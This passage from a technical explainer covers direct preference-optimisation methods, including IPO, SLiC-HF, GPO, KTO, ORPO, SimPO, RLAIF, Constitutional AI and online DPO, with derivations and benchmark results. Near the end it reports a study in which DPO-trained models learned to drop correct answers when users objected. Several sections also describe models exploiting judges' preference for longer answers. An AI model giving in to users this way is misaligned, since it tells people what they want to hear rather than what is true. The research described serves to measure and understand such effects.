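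Both answers come from μ. If μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same answers, the best policy is the only minimum.

The dataset does not contain the win rates. It contains individual judgements I, equal to 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with I, which gives

E[(h(y,y′) − I/β)²]

Averaged over all pairs, this substitution changes the loss only by a constant, even though the average of I for a given pair is p(y ≻ y′) and not the difference between two win rates. When we expand the squares, the h² terms are identical and the terms without h do not depend on the policy, so we only need to show that h × I and h × [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] have the same average.

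Write u(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that h = u(y) − u(y′). Averaging over y′ turns I into p(y ≻ μ) in the term with u(y). Averaging over y turns it into 1 − p(y′ ≻ μ) in the term with u(y′). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the average of h × I is

E[u(y) × (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)]

The other product has the same average, because the average win rate of answers from μ against one another is 1/2.

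The proof requires the two answers to be independent draws from the same distribution. Datasets that take preferred answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model violate this condition. A developer can still use the loss on such datasets, but it no longer corresponds exactly to maximising the win rate.

One step remains. Each judgement can enter the loss in either order. With y_w first, the target for h is 1/β, and with y_l first it is 0. Writing h for h(y_w,y_l), the average of the two squared errors is

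½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = E[(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))²]

At β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's increases by a factor of 148. IPO stops widening the gap at that point and narrows it if it grows further. DPO keeps widening the gap there, with a gradient weight of 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

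### The case of two answers

Suppose there are only two answers, y₁ always beats y₂, and both μ and π_ref are uniform. An answer ties with itself, which counts as half a win. Against an answer drawn from μ, the win rate of y₁ is therefore (0.5 + 1)/2 = 3/4, and that of y₂ is 1/4. The IPO policy generates y₁ with probability σ(1/(2β)).

If only 80% of people prefer y₁, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and the probability is σ(0.3/β). The table compares these results with the DPO optimum.

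| β | IPO, 80% prefer y₁ | DPO, 80% prefer y₁ | IPO, all prefer y₁ | DPO, all prefer y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.999999 | 0.993 | 1 |

β controls both methods when raters disagree, but only IPO when they are unanimous. At the same β, DPO can also move further from the reference policy than IPO in every row, so comparing the two methods at equal β can be misleading. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, IPO is also close to always choosing the winner.

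### Experiments without a language model

Azar and colleagues tested the losses on bandits instead of training language models. Bandits are simple problems in which the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers without a prompt. In the smallest problem, the policy had one adjustable number for each of three answers, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds.

In one dataset of three comparisons, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when β was large. Minimising the IPO loss on these data gives probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.23 for C at β = 1, and 0.96 for A at β = 0.1.

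Azar and colleagues designed another experiment to show that DPO eliminates any answer that has never won. The dataset, as printed, has A beating B once and B beating A once, with no comparison involving C. They report that DPO ignored the reference policy on these data. But C's parameter cancels out of both the DPO and IPO losses, so neither method would change it. Their claim holds if we add a comparison in which A beats C. DPO's best policy then gives C a probability of zero, while IPO's gives it 0.23 at β = 1.

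They also used partly circular preferences among four answers. y₁ beat y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beat y₃ 75% of the time and y₃ beat y₁ 75% of the time, while y₄ beat each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1, IPO chose y₄, while DPO chose y₁ because it beat y₂ so often.

The printed preferences do not lead to that choice if all pairs are equally common. DPO's fitted scores must reproduce each answer's total wins, so they rank the answers by average win rate, and y₄ leads y₁ by 0.69 to 0.50. Average log-odds also favour y₄, by 0.82 to 0.60. The reported result may come from the particular comparisons used in training. The worry about log-odds is still sound, because if y₁ beat y₂ 99.9% of the time, its average log-odds would rise to 1.18, above y₄'s, while its average win rate would barely change.

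The largest test had 1,000 equally good answers and 1,000 random comparisons. By chance, about 230 answers would lose every comparison they appeared in, and about as many would win every one. At low β both methods failed, and DPO pushed the probabilities of some answers that always lost down to about e⁻⁵⁷. At high β IPO stayed nearly uniform, while DPO still ignored the reference policy. With 100 answers and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, IPO approached the uniform policy with a fraction of the data DPO needed.

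This setup favours IPO because the correct policy is the reference policy, so a method that learned nothing would get a perfect result. These tests show that IPO resists random noise, but they do not measure how well it learns real differences in quality.

### Tests on language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, another direct alignment method, at seven values of β and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

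With all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. IPO declined less and ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. This agrees with the theory, particularly since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues set IPO's target for h at 1/β, which is twice the target in the original loss and so further from the reference. But the results also support early stopping, because the runs with the weakest KL constraint did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse.

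Moving less can also mean learning less. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same kind of summaries and tuned β separately for each method. A language model compared the resulting summaries on 1,000 test examples. The win rate of Rho's method exceeded its loss rate by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO and by 31 to 35 points against DPO. IPO therefore appears to have done clearly worse than DPO, although Rho reports no direct comparison between them.

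Rho's method first trains a reward model. It then sets a target for the gap in implicit reward between two answers, which is larger than the reward model predicts when the answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. Rho also tested the two adjustments separately, measuring each model's wins minus losses against the original Qwen model. Ordinary DPO scored 42 to 45 points. Reducing the gap for clear-cut pairs raised the score to between 48 and 52, while increasing the gap for close pairs raised it to between 80 and 83. Limiting how strongly the model fits clear-cut preferences therefore helped, but it accounted for a small part of the improvement.

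### Objections to IPO

A developer can avoid infinite gaps without giving up DPO's logistic loss. Label smoothing, a standard way to handle noisy labels, treats each label as wrong with some probability ε. If d is the difference in implicit reward, the loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The label-smoothed DPO loss has its minimum at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1. The gap is finite, so β controls the policy again. IPO is very cautious by this measure, because its target of d = ½ corresponds to ε = 0.38, as if each label had a 62% chance of being right.

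Rho blames IPO's poor results on its use of the same target for every pair, whether the preferred answer is slightly better or much better. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) make a similar complaint about DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. With either loss, a model can learn the strength of a preference from repeated judgements. If 80% of raters prefer y₁, the IPO target for that pair falls from 0.5/β to 0.3/β, because the other 20% of labels have a target of −0.5/β. With only one label per pair, the target is 0.5/β for every pair under IPO and infinite under DPO, so the model can learn the strength of a preference only if it can infer it from similar pairs.

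Fisch and colleagues add an explicit reward model. Their loss is also a squared error, but it replaces IPO's fixed ½ with the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. A more cautious version uses several plausible reward models. On unbiased preference data, their methods performed about as well as earlier direct methods, and on biased data they did significantly better than both DPO and IPO. This is consistent with Azar and colleagues' view that an imperfectly fitted reward model can protect the policy. However, adding a reward model gives up some of the simplicity that DPO gained by removing it.

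A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two answers. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO's target for the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers is the reference policy's gap plus 1/(2β). In the earlier example, the reference policy gave the rejected answer a log-probability 27 higher than the preferred one, so IPO can reverse the ranking only if β is below about 0.019. At β = 0.1, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still gives the rejected answer a far higher probability.

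IPO also does not fully enforce the KL penalty. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) note in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that its loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both probabilities fall by half, h does not change, and the lost probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem rules this out only when the comparisons cover every answer the reference policy can produce. They give a counterexample with three answers, one missing from the data, for which the loss has infinitely many minima. Preference datasets for language models leave out almost every possible answer, so a policy can match IPO's target on every pair and still be far from the reference policy.

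## SLiC-HF and other direct losses

A method published in May 2023, days before DPO, guards against drift from the starting model with a supervised term in its loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) called it *SLiC-HF*, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. Its loss for one pair is

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_t|x)

where y_t is a target answer for the policy to imitate and λ sets the weight of that imitation.

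The first term is a hinge loss, which is positive until the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the preferred summary of a post has a log-probability of −32 and the rejected one −30. The preferred summary is 2 behind, so the loss is 1 + 2 = 3, and training raises the preferred summary's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. If the two values are swapped, the preferred summary is 2 ahead, the loss is 0, and the first term has no effect on the policy. DPO would start with the same loss in both cases.

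The hinge loss gives the gradient a weight of 1 below the margin, however far behind the preferred answer is, and 0 above it. Below the margin, the update is the same as that of the unlikelihood baseline that failed in the DPO paper. But the updates stop once the preferred answer is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, so DPO's gradient weight is not the only possible way to limit them.

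The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on y_t, which is either a human-written answer from the fine-tuning data or the best of several answers sampled from the model. It replaces the KL penalty and doesn't require a frozen copy of the model. The fine-tuned model already gives the human-written answers a high probability, so moving far from it usually raises this loss. However, the loss depends only on the probabilities of the target answers, while a KL penalty applies to any answer the policy might generate.

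### Direct and sample-rank versions

SLiC-HF-direct takes its pairs directly from human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used 64,000 that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on other models' summaries of Reddit posts.

SLiC-HF-sample-rank first uses those comparisons to train a preference model. The fine-tuned model then generates eight summaries of each post, and the preference model ranks them. This version keeps the first stage of two-stage RLHF and replaces only the reinforcement learning.

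Zhao and colleagues tried two preference models, each with 11 billion parameters. Their reward model takes one summary and outputs the probability that it is good. Their ranking model takes two summaries and picks the better one, so it doesn't need a score for each summary, which Bradley-Terry requires. Using the ranking model to run a knockout tournament among eight summaries yields seven pairs. On held-out comparisons, the ranking model matched human preferences 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%.

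They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the ranking model compared its summaries with human-written ones, which averaged 27 words.

| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning on summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
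| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Imitating the preferred summaries added 7 points, while contrasting them with the rejected ones added 38. Some of that gain may come from length, since the summaries became at least 60% longer. With SLiC-HF-direct, they kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose the best checkpoint, so the 82.9% depended on a preference model even though the loss did not. The 86.2% may also be slightly too high, because the same ranking model labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

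The improvement came from the better preference model rather than from fresh samples alone, since the version with the reward model also used fresh samples and did no better than the direct one. Zhang (2026) reports a similar result for DPO in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Iterative versions of DPO, which collect new pairs as the policy changes, usually beat offline ones, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that a key reason is the explicit preference model the iterative versions use.

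Human raters also compared four summaries of each of 100 posts. They chose the one from the sample-rank version of SLiC-HF as best 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those of the two fine-tuned models 5% each. Zhao and colleagues did not include the direct version in their human tests.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SLiC-HF with PPO, using summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF with the ranking model by 66% to 34%. With the reward model, they preferred it by 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's policy was about an eighth of the size of the PPO model, but its preference models were nearly twice as large as the PPO model's reward model. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, at 37 or 38 words against 33, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as similar after controlling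 for length. The comparison shows that SLiC-HF can compete with PPO, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

SLiC-HF also uses computing resources more efficiently than PPO. The sample-rank version generates about as many summaries as PPO, but they all come from the same fixed model, so developers can generate and rank them in parallel before training starts. During training, only the policy has to be in memory, so its weights take up a quarter of the space that the weights of PPO's four networks need.

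### One formula for three losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) put DPO, IPO and a form of SLiC-HF into one formula in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO). They treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the model has to predict which of two answers won. Statisticians have many loss functions for such problems, and each becomes a direct alignment method through DPO's substitution of implicit rewards for rewards. If d is the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, the GPO loss is

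L_GPO = E[f(d)]

The logistic loss f(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)) gives DPO, the squared loss (d − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − d) gives a form of SLiC-HF without the supervised term. The table shows each loss and its slope at three values of d. A negative slope means that training increases d, the gap between the two answers.

| | Loss at d = −2 | Slope | Loss at d = 0 | Slope | Loss at d = 2 | Slope |
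|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 2.127 | −0.881 | 0.693 | −0.5 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| Squared (IPO) | 9 | −6 | 1 | −2 | 1 | +2 |
| Hinge (SLiC form) | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At d = 2, DPO is still widening the gap slowly, the hinge loss has stopped, and IPO is narrowing it. At d = −2, where the policy has moved in the wrong direction, IPO pushes three times as hard as at the start of training. That is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. (The target of 1 is twice the ½ in the original IPO loss, so a β of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.1 there.)

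Disagreement among raters also affects the losses differently. Suppose a share p of raters prefer y₁ and the policy can fit that pair freely. DPO's logistic loss is smallest when d equals the log-odds of p, as in reward-model training, and IPO's squared loss is smallest when d = 2p − 1. The hinge loss is smallest at d = 1 for any p between ½ and 1. If p rises from 60% to 90%, the best gap rises from 0.41 to 2.20 for DPO and from 0.2 to 0.8 for IPO, but stays at 1 for the hinge loss. A policy trained with the hinge loss therefore learns which answer the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is.

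GPO's hinge loss differs from the original SLiC-HF loss because d includes the reference policy and the original margin does not. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives log-probabilities of −121 to the preferred answer and −94 to the rejected one. SLiC-HF with δ = 1 requires the preferred answer to be 1 ahead, so the log-probability gap has to change by 28. GPO's hinge loss with β = 0.1 stops after a change of 10, when the preferred answer is still 17 behind. If people preferred the other answer, SLiC-HF would require no change, but GPO would still require a change of 10. SLiC-HF directly targets the ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured, which DPO often fails to improve.

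GPO differs from ΨPO. In ΨPO, a developer chooses what the policy should maximise and then derives a loss for it, whereas in GPO the developer chooses the loss, which determines what the policy maximises. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the GPO loss is the best policy, under the usual KL penalty, for the reward function that minimises the same loss. Both frameworks include DPO and IPO, so they are easy to confuse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), prints GPO's formula under the name ΨPO and lists SLiC-HF as a special case, with a reference model in its margin.

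### How the shape of the loss restrains the policy

Near the start of training, when d is small, a smooth loss is approximately

f(d) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) d + ½ f″(0) d²

The linear term widens the gap between the answers, and the quadratic term holds the policy near the reference. Their relative strength depends on |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss. On GPO's scale, DPO therefore needs a β about twice IPO's for the same restraint. The hinge loss is linear until d reaches 1, so it provides no restraint before then.

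The quadratic term is an average over answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty has the same form, but with answers sampled from the policy. With a direct loss, the policy can therefore stay close to the reference on the dataset's answers while drifting from it on the answers the policy generates. In their summarisation experiments, the quadratic term and the KL divergence rose together when β was large but were less closely related when β was small.

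They also compared six losses on this task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the peaks were about equally high. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss, and the best β was around 1 for the squared losses and around 10 for most of the others. The losses again performed about equally well when the language model PaLM 2 judged the summaries.

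### KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trains on single answers marked as good or bad, which companies can collect more cheaply than comparisons. If u is an answer's log-ratio, a good answer adds 1 − σ(β(u − z₀)) to the loss and a bad one adds 1 − σ(β(z₀ − u)), with optional weights to balance the two groups. The baseline z₀ is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and KTO compares u with it where DPO would use the other answer's log-ratio. The loss levels off in both directions, so an answer with a badly wrong label has little influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues base the loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, and do not derive it from the RLHF objective. They trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset and had GPT-4 compare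 its answers with those in the data. The model's answers won 63% of the comparisons after KTO training on only one answer per prompt and 60% after DPO training on all the pairs, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points on each figure.

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, drops the separate fine-tuning stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed it because fine-tuning a small model only on preferred answers also raised the probability of the rejected ones. To counter this, their loss adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss on y_w. Let p be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and p/(1 − p) its odds. The penalty is −λ log σ(log(odds of y_w/odds of y_l)). For example, if p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty is 0.51λ. Like SLiC-HF, ORPO combines imitation with a contrast between two answers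 and needs no reference model. Mistral-7B trained with ORPO won 11.3% or 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the version of the data, against 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained version of the same base model. Those differences are about the size of the standard errors. Hong and colleagues' own DPO run on Llama-2 produced text that they could not evaluate, so their direct comparisons may not show DPO at its best.

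SimPO, or simple preference optimization, keeps the fine-tuning stage and the pairs but drops the reference model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) score an answer by β times its average log-probability per token, and require the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )]

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Here β is only a scale factor, because the loss has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point. Without the division by length, the model wrote longer and worse answers. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer reaches the margin when its typical token is 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

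### Do the variants beat DPO?

Meng and colleagues tuned each method and compared the methods on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, one they had fine-tuned themselves and one already trained to follow instructions. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, own fine-tuning | Arena-Hard, own fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, instruction model | Arena-Hard, instruction model |
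|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 7.3% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

SimPO leads in every column, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced it. DPO comes second in three of the four columns, ahead of methods proposed as improvements on it.

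Li (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, with the same code and data for every method. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using pairs of the models' own solutions. Li tested DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of tests, and SimPO was significantly worse.

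| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| ORPO | 53.9% | not reported |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 85.8% |

Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point and advises developers to use ordinary DPO, but the data are less clear. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is large and missed only a strict significance threshold (p = 0.013, against a required 0.0026). The runs were also not fully independent, because a software bug kept the seeds from changing the order of the data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with the same training loss on all five seeds.

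SimPO's poor result probably comes from its settings. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. At those values, an answer pair meets the margin only when the preferred answer's typical token is 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. That is hardly possible, so the loss keeps widening the gap between them throughout training. SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is also doubtful, because it depends partly on formatting. Under a more lenient rule for finding the final answer, SimPO scored about 81% and supervised fine-tuning about 80%.

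Other recent comparisons also give little reason to abandon DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks of writing Amazon reviews in a user's style, and none consistently beat DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gave SimPO a fairer test than Li's, trying four combinations of β and γ with β between 2 and 10. On an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 5.2 points, about 1 point less than DPO with the same data.

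## How DPO, RLHF and RLAIF are classified

RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces the people who compare answers in RLHF with a language model. DPO uses the comparisons to train the policy directly instead of training a reward model. A developer can make either change without the other.

Methods also differ in whether they use offline or online data. Two-stage RLHF usually combines offline comparisons with answers the policy generates during training, so the table lists the two separately.

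| Method | Who compares answers | What the comparisons train | Timing of the comparisons | Answers the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | People | A reward model | Usually before policy training | Its own new answers |
| RLAIF | An AI model | A reward model | Usually before policy training | Its own new answers |
| DPO | People or an AI model | The policy | Before training | Stored answers, often from other models |
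| SLiC-HF | People | The policy, or a preference model that labels pairs for it | Before training | Stored answers, or samples from the fine-tuned model |
| Online DPO | Usually an AI model | The policy | During training | Its own new answers |

### Is DPO a form of RLHF?

Lambert treats DPO as a form of RLHF because it solves the same objective with the same data. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls it one of several interchangeable optimizers. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use RLHF to mean training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it, and they describe DPO, IPO and SLiC as alternatives. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) also list RLHF and DPO as separate methods in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. *Large Language Models*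 (2026), an overview for engineers, groups both under the neutral heading of preference training.

Both sides agree on the mathematics but define RLHF differently. Lambert uses the term broadly, classifying methods by what they maximise, while Guo and colleagues use it more narrowly, classifying them by how they do it. The broad usage fits DPO well, since its loss comes from the RLHF objective, but it fits some related methods badly, because SimPO has no KL penalty and KTO's loss comes from prospect theory. The narrow usage makes it sensible to ask whether DPO beats RLHF, since DPO is no longer a kind of RLHF. Neither usage suits the full name, "reinforcement learning from human feedback", because DPO on an AI model's labels involves no reinforcement learning and no direct human feedback.

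### Constitutional AI

The best-known early example of RLAIF is *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic, without human labels of harm, to decline harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

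In the first, supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model read the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, marked A and B. Its probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to 1, became the label. For example, if it gave A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1, the label was 75% for A. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these labels and then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

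People still supplied much of the data. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people made 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

Probabilities worked much better as labels than a simple choice of A or B. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. A label of 60% corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

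Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Part of that advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The workers who made the older human labels had favoured evasive answers, while those who tested the models had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result is still evidence that AI labels have a practical benefit, because a developer who changes the instructions can relabel the data without hiring people again. Too much training made the models give harsh replies and use stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

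### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison. They took existing human preference datasets for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each using a version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The policies and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

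To label a pair, PaLM 2 first generated an explanation of which answer was better and why. The researchers then read its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". Because language models tend to be influenced by the order of the answers in the prompt, the researchers ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

Human evaluators ranked the trained models' answers.

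| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the supervised model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone. Even when win rates are equal, the two sets of labels may disagree, and the two policies may make different mistakes.

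Even with a smaller judge, an Extra-Small model labeling summaries, RLAIF beat the supervised model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and had the Extra-Small judge grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, then rescaled. This "direct RLAIF" beat the supervised model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on dialogue. In the dialogue test, the policy started from the same model that served as the judge, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

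Direct RLAIF keeps reinforcement learning but needs no reward model. SLiC-HF's sample-rank version trains a preference model but uses no reinforcement learning. DPO removes both the reward model and reinforcement learning, so it is easy to treat the two removals as a single change.

### What DPO learns from an AI judge

The only feedback the DPO loss uses is which answer was preferred, so it works the same way with AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI model does, and DPO with AI labels makes the same replacement.

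UltraFeedback, released in 2023, was the first prominent open dataset of AI judgements for this purpose. Zephyr-β, trained on it with DPO in October 2023, started DPO's wide adoption. Lambert writes that AI feedback works "just as well" as human feedback for DPO and its relatives, but this is a practitioner's judgement. The controlled evidence from Lee and colleagues is for reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

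A policy trained on AI labels also learns the judge's biases. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. Suppose people are evenly divided between a long and a short answer, but the judge picks the long one 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the long answer relative to the short one by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. More labels from the same judge would only make the policy fit this bias more closely. Two-stage RLHF with the same labels has the same optimum, so the problem comes from the judge, not DPO.

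Some recent datasets have no judge for individual pairs. In "delta learning", the larger of two models always supplies the preferred answer. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what else models learn from such pairs. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

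The data contained no examples of this behaviour. About half the pairs compared answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. The best-fitting reward for such pairs favours whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including its tendency to give in. Blank and colleagues found that training only on these pairs raised the rate to 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

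KTO, ORPO and SimPO had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while supervised training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. The effect also depended on which models wrote the answers. Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 model learned from pairs of answers from many models, which a GPT model had judged, and it gave in slightly less often after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with answers from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in.

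### Online and iterative DPO

Ordinary DPO never uses judgements of the policy's own new answers. Guo and colleagues add these in a method they call online AI feedback. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. An AI judge scores each pair in both orders, and the average decides which answer is y_w and which is y_l.
3. The developer computes the usual DPO loss on these pairs, with the original fine-tuned model as the reference, and updates the policy.
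4. The updated policy writes the answers for the next step.

The third step can use the IPO or SLiC loss instead of DPO's. Changing the policy's weights also changes which answers it writes, but Guo and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient by treating the sampled answers and their labels as fixed. Each update is therefore the same as in offline DPO.

Iterative DPO collects new data less often, in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a large set of prompts, a judge or reward model labels all the pairs of answers, and the developer trains the policy on them before collecting the next set. The answers become less typical of the policy as the round goes on. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward model can also go out of date if it learned from answers unlike those the policy now writes.

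They trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small with online DPO, using PaLM 2 Large as the judge, and compared it with offline DPO on human labels. Human raters preferred the online version's summaries 64% of the time and the offline version's 8%, with ties for the rest. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpful dialogue, and 60% and 4% for harmless dialogue. On summaries, online training helped the other losses at least as much, with raters preferring the online version 65% to 4% for IPO and 71% to 2% for SLiC. When raters chose the best of four models' summaries, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. Online DPO's summaries were longer, but they were also rated higher among summaries of similar length.

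Online DPO differs from offline DPO in this comparison by using both new answers and a different judge. Results with smaller judges show how much the judge matters. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, as evaluated by Google's Gemini Pro.

| Judge during training | Against supervised fine-tuning | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
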